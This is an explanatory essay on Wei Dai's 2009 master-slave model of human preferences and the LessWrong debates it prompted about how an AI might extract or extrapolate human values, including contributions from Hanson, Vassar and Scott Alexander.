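# Wei Dai's master-slave model of human preferences

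## What is the master-slave model, and what was it built to test?

The master-slave model of human preferences is a thought experiment about what people want and how a machine might find out. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, presented it in *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*, posted on 29 December 2009 on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and artificial intelligence. The model describes a simplified person with two parts. An unconscious part, the master, seeks health, sex, status and power. A conscious part, the slave, does all the talking and acting, and sincerely holds other values that the master has given it. Wei Dai offered the model as a test case to anyone who wanted an AI to work out human values and act on them.

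### The problem in 2009

Many LessWrong contributors expected that someone would eventually build an AI far more capable than its makers, and that it would pursue whatever goal they gave it. Nobody knew how to specify a goal that would be safe for such an AI to pursue. One option was to have the AI take its goal from people. It would study what they want, refine that, and act on the result.

The tidying matters because decision theory, the formal study of choice, uses utility functions, which assign a number to every possible outcome. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected number. Human preferences rarely take this form. Someone may plan in January to save the year's bonus and in December, having learned nothing new, prefer to spend it. Wei Dai noted in the comments under the post that decision theorists routinely call preferences irrational when they shift like this over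 time or when no utility function can represent them.

Preference extraction means deriving a well-defined set of preferences from a person for an AI to act on. Extrapolation goes further by working out what the person would want if they knew more and reasoned better. The best-known extrapolation proposal was coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), put forward in 2004 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong. Under CEV, an AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, to the extent that those idealised wishes agree.

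Either procedure has to separate terminal values, which are things a person wants for their own sake, from instrumental values, which are things the person wants only as a means to something else. For example, a concertgoer takes the bus in order to hear the music. An AI that mistook the bus ride for a terminal value would keep providing rides even when the concertgoer no longer needed them to get to the concert.

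Wei Dai worried that this sorting might turn out very differently from what people expect. He first raised this earlier that December, in a comment in CannibalSmith's *Open Thread* (2009), a LessWrong page for miscellaneous discussion. The economist Robin Hanson had been arguing that most of what people do is really status-seeking. Wei Dai asked whether, if Hanson is right, an AI that tried to extract our values would mostly find "status" and classify charity or a curiosity about decision theory as mere means.

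The post turns that question into a test, which is to run a procedure for extracting or extrapolating preferences on the imaginary agent and see whether the output matches our intuitions about what the agent's preferences really are. Wei Dai acknowledged that nobody had such a procedure, so in practice the agent was a basis for discussing how to design one, or how people might make their own preferences more rational. A toy model suits this purpose because Wei Dai stipulated everything about how the agent works. If a proposer still can't say what the right output is, the gap is in the proposal and can't be blamed on the state of neuroscience, as it could be with a real person.

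### How the agent works

The master's terminal values are health, sex, status and power, which a fairly simple utility function could represent. These values never change, but the master revises its strategy when circumstances shift.

The slave alone decides what the agent says and does, so the master must get its way by changing what the slave wants. The master can reinforce the slave directly with pleasure and pain, for instance by making it feel pleasure when it finds something tasty to eat. It can also add or remove the slave's terminal values.

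The slave seeks pleasure, avoids pain, and otherwise wants whatever the master has most recently written into it. Normally it doesn't know this is happening. Pleasure and pain seem to follow certain events, and the slave learns to anticipate them. Its other interests come and go for no reason it can see.

In Wei Dai's example of a number theorist, the master initially wants status and has found that this agent could win it as a mathematician, so it makes the slave obsessed with number theory. The slave now sincerely wants theorems for their own sake and knows only that the subject is fascinating. It picks the problems and does the work, since the master cannot. The master's goal is the reputation that may follow, which the slave sees as a by-product.

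Then the circumstances change. Wei Dai does not say how, but perhaps the mathematician has risen as far as mathematics will take them. The master still wants status and power, but public life now offers a better route to them, so it rewrites the slave's values again. The slave experiences this as a revelation that abstract mathematics is a waste of time and that it ought to go into politics and philanthropy. It does not know that the master engineered the change. Wei Dai later explained that the model for this character was Bertrand Russell, who began in mathematical logic and devoted much of his later life to political causes.

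At every stage, then, the same interest is terminal for the slave and instrumental for the master. If a procedure for extracting the agent's preferences must classify the interest as one or the other, more facts about the agent won't help, because all the facts are already known. Wei Dai considered three candidates for the right output (the preferences of the agent as a whole, those of the slave alone, or some compromise between the two) but did not settle on one.

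Extrapolation does not obviously avoid this problem. Its natural first step would be to tell the slave about the master, since the slave lacks that knowledge. One commenter asked what the slave would then say should be done. Wei Dai did not know, and replied that this was one of the questions he was asking in the post.

### The master is part of the mind

The master in Wei Dai's model is a part of the unconscious mind that can watch what the conscious mind thinks and does, and respond to it. Many readers take the master to be evolution. This misreading began in the comments, where one reader said the master was evolution and the slave was the brain. Wei Dai rejected this and pointed to Hanson's comment for the intended reading.

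The master can rewrite the slave's values within one person's lifetime, for example by giving a mathematician a new passion when their career stalls. Natural selection cannot do this because it works over generations, by favouring some genes over others.

A similar exchange had already taken place in the *Open Thread*. A user called EStokes compared status with inclusive genetic fitness, the measure of reproductive success (one's own and one's relatives') on which natural selection operates. EStokes suggested that both may be reasons why people do things without being anything they consciously strive for, so neither should count as a terminal value. Wei Dai answered that a typical human mind, including its unconscious parts, clearly does strive for status. He added that it does not strive for fitness in the same way, since far more people are indifferent to having more children than to having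 more status.

A good deal hangs on this. If the master were evolution, hardly anyone would think an AI owed it anything, because evolution is a process that happened to our ancestors and has no claim on us. A master inside the skull is harder to wave away, since its aims are in some sense the person's own. (Whether human minds really contain such a thing is a separate dispute.)

### Four familiar features of people

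Wei Dai lists four things about human preferences that the model would explain.

People want pleasure, yet most of them recoil from wireheading, which means stimulating the brain's pleasure system directly instead of obtaining the things that normally cause pleasure. This would be hard to explain if people simply maximised pleasure. In the model, a wirehead has little prospect of sex, status or power, so the master gives the slave a terminal value against wireheading. The slave then refuses to wirehead but cannot fully explain why. The master also has a motive that Wei Dai does not mention, which is that a slave with its own supply of pleasure would no longer respond to the pleasure the master provides.

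People also deny that they are after status. The number theorist says that the attraction is the mathematics, and this is true, though it may look like a lie to an observer who has noticed how closely the choice of problems tracks prestige. The slave controls what the agent says, and it loves mathematics and knows of no other motive. This is a problem for any method of extracting preferences that relies on asking people what they want, because even perfectly honest answers would leave out what the master wants.

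The model explains the corrupting effect of power as a change in terminal values. Suppose the number theorist is now in politics and full of altruism. The altruism is useful to the master because it moves the slave to seek power, and the slave can honestly say that it wants power only in order to help people. Once the power is secure, the master no longer needs the altruism and often drops it. The politician then enjoys the office without having been a fraud from the start or given way to temptation later, which are the usual explanations.

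Finally, people's interests are varied, and they change. Some people seem to want abstract art, sport, model trains or astronomy for their own sake. Here Wei Dai contrasts the model with an earlier account of human values, Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). That essay asks why natural selection, which favours only inclusive genetic fitness, produced creatures who care about many things and hardly at all about fitness. For millions of years before any animal could reason about distant consequences, brains learned from rewards. Animals evolved to find rewarding the things that had tended to go with reproduction, such as sugar and fat, sex, allies and the discovery of useful truths. When our ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get more of what already felt rewarding. Rebuilding the brain around the single goal of fitness would have been a far larger change than selection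 could make. The single criterion of fitness therefore produced what Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire", which is why people enjoy chocolate and use contraception.

Wei Dai accepts this as an explanation of why human values are not simple, but says it does not explain why one person's interests differ so much from another's, or why they can change for no apparent reason. People largely share the same shards, such as the taste for sugar and the wish for standing among their peers, so the shards alone cannot explain why one sibling takes up astronomy and the other takes up model trains. A master can explain the difference, because it looks for whatever will benefit this person in this setting, and looks again when the setting changes.

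The two accounts fit together well enough, since status and sex are both on Yudkowsky's list and among the master's aims. One could read the master as a few of Yudkowsky's shards with a planner added. But the planner is too easy an explanation, because a master that can install any value can be made to fit any hobby after the fact, even model trains, where it is hard to see what status the master would expect to gain.

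### What came from Hanson

Wei Dai says that Hanson's writings largely inspired the post. Hanson had been arguing for the underlying idea for years. In *The End of Hypocrisy?*, a mailing-list message, Hanson (2003) suggested that humans have evolved so that most espouse high ideals but follow them mainly under social pressure. Hanson's *Resolving Your Hypocrisy* (2006) gives examples: we say that we choose our professions to help others, though prestige and income better explain the choice, and that we marry to help our partners, though sex and security better explain it.

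That essay also contains the closest precursor to the slave. Hanson compares the conscious mind to a company's public relations department, which writes a high-minded story about what the company does and gets it into the official record. The department has a little influence on policy, because it can warn the boss that a plan will look bad, but the company mostly pursues profit. By 2008 Hanson had generalized the idea. In *Politics isn't about Policy*, which Arjun Panickssery has reposted in the collection *Our Motives*, Hanson lists over a dozen activities whose advertised purpose is supposedly not what mainly drives them. He claims, for example, that charity is not about helping and research is not about progress.

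Wei Dai took from Hanson the low hidden motives, the high conscious ones, and the idea that the conscious part does not know the difference. In Hanson's account, the conscious part is a public relations department that describes decisions mostly made elsewhere, so people profess one thing and do another. In a passage quoted that same December in Credit Writedowns' *Humans are built to be hypocritical* (2009), Hanson attributes this partly to stupidity, which stops us noticing our hypocrisy, and partly to insincerity, which stops us minding it. Wei Dai's slave, by contrast, is sincere and is the part that acts, so the number theorist who preaches number theory also does it. Any hypocrisy lies in how the slave came by its values, and the slave played no part in that.

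This makes the problem harder for an AI. An observer could hope to learn what a hypocrite really wants by ignoring the speeches and watching the behaviour. But over any short period, the number theorist's words and behaviour both suggest that mathematics is the goal.

### What the toy leaves out

Wei Dai calls the agent a toy and says it does not capture every feature of human preference. The aim was to include enough human features to make an invented ethical problem relevant to the real one. When a commenter asked whether to take the distinction between a conscious slave and an unconscious master literally, Wei Dai said readers could assume it if that helped, but that in real life nobody is certain what is conscious. Perhaps the master is conscious too but cannot speak. Another commenter thought two means of control were too few, and that a better story would have the master tampering with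 the slave's beliefs as well as its values.

Wei Dai singles out akrasia, the failure to do what one sincerely judges best, as an omission from the model. The omission is large because akrasia is how most people experience conflict between parts of their own minds. *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* (2009), by Scott Alexander, writing as Yvain, had discussed akrasia on LessWrong a few months earlier. It considers a drinker who swears that family matters more than whiskey but keeps drinking. On what Alexander calls the naive theory, the drinker really wants to stop, but an unconscious force hijacks their actions. On the cynic's theory, the drinker really wants to drink, and the conscious mind produces a more respectable story. Alexander points out that both theories describe the same mechanism, in which the conscious mind determines what the person says and the unconscious mind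 determines what they do, and that the theories differ only over which preference to call real.

Wei Dai's agent works differently. Its conscious part, the slave, controls both what the agent says and what it does, so the agent never pours a drink it has sincerely resolved not to pour. If the master wanted the agent to drink, it would have to make the slave want the whiskey, and the slave would then have no struggle to report.

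## Whose preferences should an AI take from such an agent?

An AI that knew everything Wei Dai stipulated about the number theorist would still have to decide whom to serve. *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* briefly discusses each of the three candidates, and Wei Dai admits at the end that he doesn't really understand the case for compromise. Most of the replies came from readers in the comments.

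### The agent as a whole

If the AI treats the agent as one individual, the master's values are terminal and everything the slave cares about is instrumental. Wei Dai argues for this by comparing the slave to the many subroutines that do small jobs in every mind, such as the one that keeps a person upright on a walk to the shops. Anyone who studied that subroutine in isolation would conclude that balance was its terminal value, but nobody would count balance among the walker's terminal values. The slave also works towards goals that another part of the mind has set, and Wei Dai asks why we should treat it differently.

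The commenter pjeby thought the post credited the slave with much that the master does. He or she compared the conscious mind in real people to a computer's graphics chip, an extra processor that draws pictures for the main one. If that is right, an AI that served only the conscious mind would be serving an auxiliary part of the person.

An AI that accepted the subroutine argument would treat number theory as only a means to an end, like the concertgoer's bus ride. If it found an easier way to make the agent famous, it would stop helping with the theorems. The slave would be appalled, but the AI would take its protest only as a sign that a subroutine had missed its target. An AI serving many people would face the further difficulty that it could give them all more mathematics but not more status, since status is largely a matter of rank.

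A commenter under *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* objected to a similar argument by the economist Bryan Caplan, who had suggested that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder who would stop washing their hands at gunpoint must simply prefer to wash them. The commenter replied that, by that reasoning, a person with a broken foot isn't injured, because they too could climb the stairs at gunpoint. People surely mean more by "myself" than the combined output of their brain.

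This is a stronger objection to Caplan than to the subroutine argument, because Caplan infers a single set of wants from a person's behaviour, while Wei Dai's argument relies on knowing which part of the mind set the other's goals. But the remark about "myself" applies to both. People don't usually count every aim that some part of their brain pursues as their own, so an AI that sides with the master needs a reason to count the master's aims as the person's.

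### The slave alone

Wei Dai answers the subroutine argument by saying that the slave is conscious and the master is not, and that perhaps only conscious beings matter morally. He credits this position to Scott Alexander, who had defended it when writing about akrasia. Alexander saw no reason to care what unconscious minds think because, unlike conscious minds, they are not potentially rational, informed by morality or capable of felt experience.

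Not all of this argument applies to Wei Dai's agent. The master has consistent aims and adapts its plans to circumstances, so it looks at least as rational as the slave. The slave has only the morality the master gave it. The argument then depends on felt experience, which Wei Dai allowed the master might also have.

Yudkowsky had given a more personal defence of the conscious side in a comment under Hanson's *Resolving Your Hypocrisy*. He accepted that the causes of his actions might sometimes differ from what the voice in his head took them to be, but said that his ideals were still the ones he had chosen and that his remaining task was to enforce that choice. Wei Dai's slave can't say quite this, because the master chose its values, but it could still say that it endorses them now.

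Wei Dai also points out that the slave runs things from day to day and could overthrow the master. For example, an altruistic slave could program an altruistic AI and switch it on before the master had time to delete the slave's altruism. But the slave's chance of winning gives an outside AI no reason to think that the slave ought to win.

The AI also can't choose the slave on the grounds that it is kinder than the master. One reader, picturing the agent as an alien, asked whether the slave might help a weaker stranger while the master would use the stranger or take them apart. Wei Dai replied that the slave would help only if the master had given it suitable values by the time it met the stranger, and that the master might help too if this won it status or power from others. Another commenter added that an altruistic slave might take the stranger apart, even at great sacrifice to itself,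 for a cause the master didn't care about.

Wei Dai's own objection to serving the slave is that its values are neither stable nor consistent, so the result depends on when and in what circumstances the AI extracts them. An AI would devote itself to theorems if it examined the number theorist at 30, but to philanthropy if it examined the same person at 50. Wei Dai says only that this randomness "seems wrong". Part of the unease is probably that a powerful AI might act on the result for a very long time.

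Michael Vassar, another commenter, asked what was wrong with randomness. People who want something for its own sake go on wanting it after they learn that chance played a part, and they generally still want it on reflection. Vassar thought this was especially clear in romance. For example, a couple who met because one of them missed a train don't love each other less for knowing it.

That is a good answer to a worry about where values come from. Wei Dai worries instead about which of a person's successive values the AI will act on, and the analogy with love is less reassuring on that point. A closer parallel is a machine that finds out whom you love on one afternoon and arranges the rest of your life around that person. If you later fell in love with somebody else, you would have grounds for complaint, even if both loves began by chance.

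Vassar also speculated that game theory might remove the randomness. There may be many near-copies of the same agent, in other branches of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics or in distant regions of a very large universe. By chance, some will love mathematics and others philanthropy. His idea seems to be that if they all follow the same decision procedure, each can expect the others to choose as it does, so each gains by giving some weight to the others' values. They would then all favour much the same mixture of values, and it would matter less which one the AI examined.

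The timing of putting the slave above the master looks more troubling when the person is a child. The commenter whpearson imagined a boy who, after this change, would forever like sweets and Xbox games and think girls are icky. The commenter argued that we need a higher-level moral rule that lets the master keep shaping the slave until the person matures, so that growing up remains possible.

A commenter called Roko replied that it would be good for the boy to stay as he was. He said society forces children to become normal adults. Roko was glad he was no longer obsessed with Xbox games, but said the changes had been a disaster for his self of fifteen years earlier, "tantamount to death".

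In passing, whpearson had remarked that it is unsurprising that we think our goals improve as we grow up. We judge the old goals by the new ones. The number theorist at 50 thinks the mathematics was a waste of time, and at 30 would probably have thought the same of a career in politics. The AI therefore can't use approval in hindsight to choose which moment's preferences to adopt. The model doesn't set an age of maturity either, because the master never stops editing the slave's goals, so whpearson's rule needs a standard of maturity from outside the model.

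Another commenter considered a slave to which the master has given a terminal value against being modified, and which doesn't realise that the master could still modify it. The commenter thought that a Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for one that is safe and beneficial, should protect this slave. But protecting the slave would mean freezing it at one moment. If the AI instead keeps up with the slave's values as they change, the master can redirect the AI by rewriting the slave, so over a lifetime the AI would serve the master's strategy much as the slave always has.

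### A compromise in numbers

A compromise with the master might make the timing problem less severe, because the master's values stay the same. The following example was made up for illustration, and its figures don't come from Wei Dai or the comments.

An AI has 100 units of resources to divide among mathematics, poverty relief and the person's own status. Each party assigns a weight to each of the three, and its weights add up to 1. Its utility is the sum of each weight times the logarithm of the corresponding share:

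$$U = w_1 \log x_1 + w_2 \log x_2 + w_3 \log x_3$$

The logarithm makes each further unit worth less than the one before. An extra unit for mathematics adds roughly the weight on mathematics divided by the share it already has. At the best split, an extra unit adds the same amount wherever it goes, since otherwise the party would gain by moving units. Each share is therefore proportional to its weight, so a party with weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0 wants a split of 70/30/0.

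For an equal-weight compromise, the AI averages the two parties' utilities. The average has the same form as before, with weights halfway between the two parties' weights, so the best split is the average of their ideal splits.

| | Mathematics | Poverty relief | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slave at 30 | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Slave at 50 | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Master at either age | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Equal-weight compromise at 30 | 35 | 15 | 50 |
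| Equal-weight compromise at 50 | 10 | 40 | 50 |

If the AI serves the slave alone, waiting from age 30 to 50 reduces the units given to mathematics by 50. The compromise halves that loss to 25. The AI can reduce the dependence on timing further only by giving more weight to the master and less to the slave. If the master's weight rises to nine-tenths, mathematics loses just 5 units, from 7 down to 2, but status gets 90 units at both ages.

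Giving the two parties equal weight is a moral choice. The model doesn't imply that half is a fair share for a part of the mind that may feel nothing. The meaning of "equal" also depends on a convention. If one doubles all the slave's weights, the slave still wants the same split, but the AI counts the slave's preferences twice as heavily, and the compromise at 30 becomes roughly 47/20/33. Requiring each party's weights to add up to 1 prevents this, but that requirement is a decision about how to compare the two parties and can't be derived from facts about the agent.

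If an AI knew the whole life in advance, it could leave out the master and average the slave's values at 30 and 50. This gives 45/55/0 no matter when the AI examines the person, and resembles Vassar's trade between copies, but within one life. The AI would still have to decide how much weight to give each period. It would also influence the later slave's values by changing the circumstances they depend on.

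### Hanson's case for inner peace

Wei Dai thought that compromise best matched Hanson's position, and asked for someone to explain the rationale. Hanson had given one earlier that year in *Prefer Peace* (2009). He had just advised readers to look for versions of their ideals that they could more easily admit serve ordinary ends. Most commenters weren't interested and wanted help making their preferred side of the mind win. Hanson replied that no side within a person is strong enough to win cleanly, so all-out war risks total destruction, and every side can expect to get more of what it wants from a deal.

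Hanson's colleague Caplan objected on Econlib (2009) that some parties surely have a comparative advantage in conflict, or at least expect to, and that a conflict needs only one willing combatant. In an addition to *Prefer Peace*, Hanson conceded that parties can't always enforce deals, that showing interest in a deal may send the wrong signal, and that a party may have to threaten conflict to get good terms. But he maintained that for any conflict, some deal would be better for each party.

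Rob, one of Caplan's readers, explained why this might be true. Fighting uses up resources, so if nobody overrates their own chances, a deal can give each side what it would expect to get by fighting, plus a share of what the fight would have wasted. Rob added that this fails if the parties want a single thing they can't divide.

*Gains from Trade through Compromise*, an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with preventing large-scale suffering, argues that compromise can benefit both sides even when fighting wastes nothing. When two sets of values are not complete opposites, a mixed policy can often satisfy each side more than it would expect from a winner-take-all gamble. The numerical example is an extreme case. A party that lost the gamble would get nothing it valued, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so both parties would prefer the even split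 to any real risk of losing. If each additional unit were worth as much as the last, an even split and a coin toss would be equally good.

In a comment under Wei Dai's post, Hanson applies the idea to the toy agent. He first asks what the master and slave are in conflict over. The master notices slowly and imprecisely when the slave's values need changing, and the slave suffers because it can't see the changes coming. Both would gain if the slave held values closer to the master's, which would need adjusting less often. For example, the number theorist might care from the start about doing useful intellectual work that people admire, and could keep that interest after moving into politics. The slave could also keep its illusion of control, which matters to it and does the master no harm.

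Hanson saw a large problem with this. He calls the gap between the slave's values and the master's "hypocrisy", and it helps persuade other people to associate with the person. A politician who sincerely wants to help the poor attracts more allies than one who also wants to be admired for it. Someone who reduces this inner conflict may therefore become more honest with others but lose substantial support from them.

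The slave also makes most of the concessions in this bargain. Its values move towards the master's, while the master gives up only some editing that it would no longer need to do. Because the bargain changes what the slave wants, an AI that arrives beforehand must still decide how to weigh the slave's present values against the master's.

### When the slave can win

Wei Dai found Hanson's account reasonable for day-to-day dealings between master and slave. He then imagined a slave that could take over completely before the master could stop it, either by modifying itself or by creating a powerful AI with values the slave chose. He asked whether that slave would have an ethical obligation to respect the master's preferences.

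Hanson found a complete takeover hard to imagine without a complete redesign of the human mind, since neither part can function without the other. A reader pointed out that the question explicitly involved all-powerful AIs. Hanson replied that it was hard to form reliable opinions about such a redesign because there were so many possibilities that he hardly knew where to begin. The reader then asked for the simplest extrapolation from Hanson's general outlook, with as many disclaimers as he liked, but Hanson didn't offer one.

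The question is awkward for Hanson because *Prefer Peace* recommends a deal on the ground that neither side can win cleanly, and a slave with a powerful AI can. A commenter on Econlib called peco had noticed that if all the harm from a conflict falls on one side, the other has no incentive to compromise. Self-interest then gives the slave no reason to spare the master, so any remaining reason must be moral. That depends on whether the master is the kind of thing that can have a claim on anyone, and both Yudkowsky and Alexander came to deny that it is.

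The commenter wedrifid thought we don't need to look for an objectively right way to extract preferences, because the people doing it can take whichever preferences they want. If wedrifid were the slave, the master's preferences would count exactly as much as the slave cared about the master's goals. Vassar argued similarly that we are the slave and we are designing the AI, so whatever we choose to do already expresses our preferences. Those preferences might include some concern for the master. We might also help the master without wanting to, by following a principle Vassar credits to the novelist Vernor Vinge, that we should treat weaker beings as we would want stronger ones to treat us.

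This does settle who makes the decision. There is no neutral judge outside the agent, and even an equal-weight compromise would need someone conscious to choose it and write it into the AI. The argument is less help to someone building an AI for other people, whose slaves and masters have no part in the design. For an alien species, wedrifid was content to pick whichever part had the more appealing preferences, even if this meant neglecting or destroying the other. Wedrifid expected to pick the slave in most cases, and expected most slaves to sympathize with their masters enough to offer them something. Few people would want a stranger to choose between the parts of their mind in this way.

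The timing problem arises here too, because the slave designs the AI at a particular age, with whatever values the master has installed by then. A master that wants power has a strong reason to care about such a project, and it can rewrite the designer's values at any point before the AI is switched on.

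## Does a human mind really contain a master with its own goals?

Two of the three answers to Wei Dai's question work only if there is a master. In one, the AI gives weight to the master's aims, and in the other, it brokers a deal between master and slave. If human minds contain only a jumble of urges and habits, the AI could do neither, and would have only the conscious person's unstable values to consider.

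A master must be able to change its methods while keeping its aims, so hidden motives alone would not be enough to make one. Whatever drives a moth to circle a lamp, for example, won't try another way to reach its goal when the lamp goes out.

### Dead masters

In the comments under Wei Dai's post, Yudkowsky accepted part of the model. He suggested that humans are slaves with "dead masters", driven by remnants of evolution that don't plan.

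Wei Dai asked what, in that case, changes our interests in such an apparently purposeful way. He had given much the same reply to Yudkowsky's essay on the shards of desire.

Michael Vassar probably gave the best answer to this question, though he meant it as an objection to the mathematics example. He thought a status-seeking master was unlikely to install a passion for number theory. When someone brought up Isaac Newton, who gained a great deal of status, Vassar replied that too few people gain status through mathematics to justify the number who take it up, or their talent. He proposed instead that people have a general mechanism for directing attention, which responds to social encouragement with obsession. Societies need some members to get very good at unnatural tasks, such as digging dirt or hunting whales, and these tasks vary too much between habitats for evolution to fix them in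 advance. Such a mechanism could easily misfire and produce an obsession with number theory.

Vassar's mechanism would also make people's interests look purposeful, because encouragement and status tend to come from the same places. But it responds to encouragement a person has already received, whereas a master looks ahead. A master would therefore move someone from a field where they are still praised to one with better prospects where nobody has encouraged them yet, which Vassar's mechanism mostly would not do. Wei Dai's number theorist could be an example of either, since the story leaves out who was encouraging whom.

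Vassar's other objection was that torture wouldn't hurt if the master could withhold pain when it did the master no good. A master that steers the slave with pain should be able to do this. A defender could reply that the pain of torture protects the body by making the victim give in, but that doesn't explain the pain of surgery before anaesthetics, when the patient's best hope was to lie still. This is a serious problem for the claim that the master controls pain, but it doesn't apply to a master that can edit only the slave's interests.

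P. J. Eby, the commenter pjeby who likened the conscious mind to a graphics chip, also objected to the form of the explanation, because the model replaces one homunculus with two. A homunculus is a little person inside the head whose behaviour needs as much explaining as the whole person's. Calling a part of the brain an agent doesn't explain how that part forms a plan, even if one accepts homunculi in a toy model.

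### A sincere press office

Scott Alexander's *Conflicts Between Mental Subagents* (2010) keeps the two parts but rebuilds the model to include akrasia, which Wei Dai had left out. Alexander calls the parts U, for unconscious, and C, for conscious. U wants things like sex, status and survival. Admitting to these goals makes a person less popular, and most people are bad at lying about them. So the mind walls off a small area, C, convinces it that its goals are all admirable, and gives it control of speech. When somebody asks what you value, C answers with compassion and honour, and nobody detects a lie because C believes what it says.

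So far, this resembles Hanson's public relations department. Alexander then asks what would happen if U controlled every action and C controlled only speech. The person would be a perfect hypocrite, whose words bore no relation to their actions. Other people would notice and stop making agreements with them, which is dangerous when so much depends on each side keeping its word. C would notice too. After C had sworn eternal love twenty times and U had left the next day each time, C would start to doubt its vows and could no longer make them sincerely.

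U therefore has to spend something on C's principles. Alexander's example is a man in love with a woman who would admire someone who cares about rainforests. Whether U lets him donate to the World Wildlife Fund depends on how much her good opinion matters, how far the gift would convince her, and what it costs. Put as a formula, U allows the gift when

$$v \times \Delta p > c$$

where $v$ is the value to U of her believing in his principles, $\Delta p$ is how much the gift raises the probability that she does, and $c$ is the cost. If her belief is worth $2,000 to U and a gift makes it 5 percentage points likelier, U will pay up to $100. It will refuse if the charity accepts nothing under $1,000. (The formula and the first two figures are an illustration, since Alexander makes the argument in words.)

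If a man gave only when his date was watching, C would still get suspicious. So U also lets him give a token amount to a stranger with a good pitch when nobody is watching. Alexander calls this self-signalling, in which one part of the mind tries to convince another.

Alexander gives an example from a few weeks earlier, when he saw a beggar and crossed the street. That makes little sense as a way of getting what he wanted, because either he wanted the beggar to have his money or he didn't. It makes sense for U, because passing the beggar would have forced it either to give him money or to let C discover that it was less compassionate than it thought. Crossing the street avoided both. This worked only while C wasn't paying attention, and Alexander expected to stop doing it once he had thought it through.

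Akrasia follows from the same arrangement. U supports C's goals only enough to keep other people and C convinced. Someone can sincerely believe that saving a child's life, which Alexander priced at about $900, matters more than a plasma television, and still keep buying televisions. Most people never notice the contradiction. Those who do find an excuse or, if they are too honest for that, feel puzzled and call it akrasia.

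U also does better if C doesn't reason too well. An environmentalist who works out that they ought to cycle to work must either stop driving there or lose some credibility. Alexander supposes that U has therefore partly crippled C, leaving it good at language but inclined to invent justifications for whatever U has decided. He cites the psychologist Daniel Wegner for a case in which experimenters cause a movement by magnetically stimulating the subject's brain, and the subject gives a plausible reason for moving.

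Alexander admits to two large gaps in his theory. He can't predict when C will openly criticise U, as when a nervous flyer says that planes are safe but their stupid brain panics anyway. He also can't explain how U learns from C's reasoning. It takes language to understand that a passenger shouting slogans and holding a countdown timer is a threat, yet the fear that follows is U's. Eby didn't think this second gap existed, because U can react to what a person imagines or remembers as well as to what they see. Alexander also says that his theory covers only one type of akrasia, and he attributes others to people's habit of overvaluing immediate rewards and to the way the brain is wired.

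### Epicycles

A commenter called Psychohistorian compared the theory to epicycles, the extra circles that ancient astronomers added to rescue a mistaken model of the planets. The commenter argued that if the problem was that people lie badly, evolving a better poker face would have been easier than evolving consciousness.

BenP complained that Alexander had given no plausible evolutionary path to U and C. Without such a path, one can assign them any motives that fit the data. Alexander answered that the pressures were clear enough, since a person who couldn't signal would be unsuccessful and one who signalled but never acted would be unconvincing. He added that many well-established traits lack a step-by-step genetic history. But pressure for a finished trait doesn't show that its early stages were useful. The commenter xamdam noted that an ape might want a C to get into polite society,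 but apes had to create polite society first. Nisan replied that once others expect people to have a C, anyone without one looks less trustworthy. This is a better explanation of why C would persist than of how it began.

Other readers doubted the division itself. JanetK argued that people have one mind, which is aware of some of its activity, and that akrasia shows only that this mind is sometimes conflicted. On this view, "the unconscious" is a name for everything outside awareness, and there is no reason to expect it to have a coherent set of goals. Eby thought the pursuit of status couldn't explain as much as the model needs it to. Babies will press a pedal that moves a mobile over the crib until they have mastered it, and then lose interest. Nobody supposes they do this for status, though it looks a lot like an adult taking up a hobby and later dropping it.

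Alexander defended his model by saying he knew of no other that tried to explain mental conflict comprehensively without skipping the hard parts. He called it obviously crazy, but no crazier than the data required. The commenter cousin_it did derive one prediction from it, that people should suffer less akrasia when they can impress others only by finishing something, and more when being seen to work on it is enough. Looking back over their own life, cousin_it wasn't sure this was true.

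### Wildfires and biscuits

The 2010 version of U weighs the downsides of its actions, manages its reputation and, when necessary, uses complicated plots to deceive C. In 2011, Alexander described the unconscious very differently when replying to Hanson and others who had said that the fair thing to do was to negotiate with it.

Alexander replied that one should negotiate only with intelligent beings. Offering tornadoes fake villages to destroy in exchange for sparing real ones might seem to benefit both sides, but tornadoes can't keep agreements. He argued that the unconscious responds to stimuli and rewards, and a "deal" is neither. This doesn't mean that people should suppress every urge. Firefighters allow controlled burns because they have learned that putting out every small fire leaves more fuel for a huge one, not because they want to be fair to the fire.

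He supports this with a test for whether a desire is a real preference. Someone with a real preference would press a button that brought about the outcome they want, and would avoid a button that removed the desire. A boy who wants to be an astronaut passes both parts of the test. He would press a button that made him one and avoid a button that removed the ambition, because then he would never go into space. A dieter who feels an urge to eat the cookie on the table fails both parts. The dieter has no urge to press a button that would teleport a cookie from the shop into their stomach, and would gladly press one that removed the urge.

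Some unconscious drives look more capable than the one in the cookie example. If none were, there would be no master to bargain with. One reader pointed out that people who want heroin will invent new ways to get it, not just repeat what worked before. Another hated procrastinating but avoided anti-procrastination techniques for fear that they might work. The urge to procrastinate behaves like the boy's ambition here, since it resists its own removal. It is still far from a lifelong strategy for gaining power, and Alexander's test is useful because it allows for intermediate cases.

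### Believing for an audience

Alexander's press office depends on the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers's older idea that people deceive themselves to deceive others better. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested this idea on 288 people in Munich. Everyone took an intelligence test and belonged to an anonymous group of four. The experimenters then told half of them that they could earn €15 by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. Before these meetings, everyone privately estimated the chance that they had finished in the top two of their group, under a payment rule that rewarded honest estimates.

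Those who expected to do some persuading put their chances at 62.0% on average, and the others at 57.8%. This result is fragile on its own, because without one very pessimistic member of the control group it is no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A follow-up with 400 people found a larger gap, 60.8% against 54.4%.

The experimenters also tested whether confidence helped the persuaders. Each persuader saw a coloured ball that correctly showed, three times out of four, whether they had made the top two, so some got good or bad news by mistake. Among people with the same true result, good news raised the interviewers' ratings by about 5.7 percentage points, even though each persuader said only one set sentence giving their estimated chance of having made the top two. Part of the effect came from the number they gave and part from how they came across.

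Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found that people overrate their performance when they expect to persuade others. When participants had the chance to find out how they had done, they searched in ways likely to bring good news. The study is only partly an independent check, because team member William von Hippel had developed the theory with Trivers.

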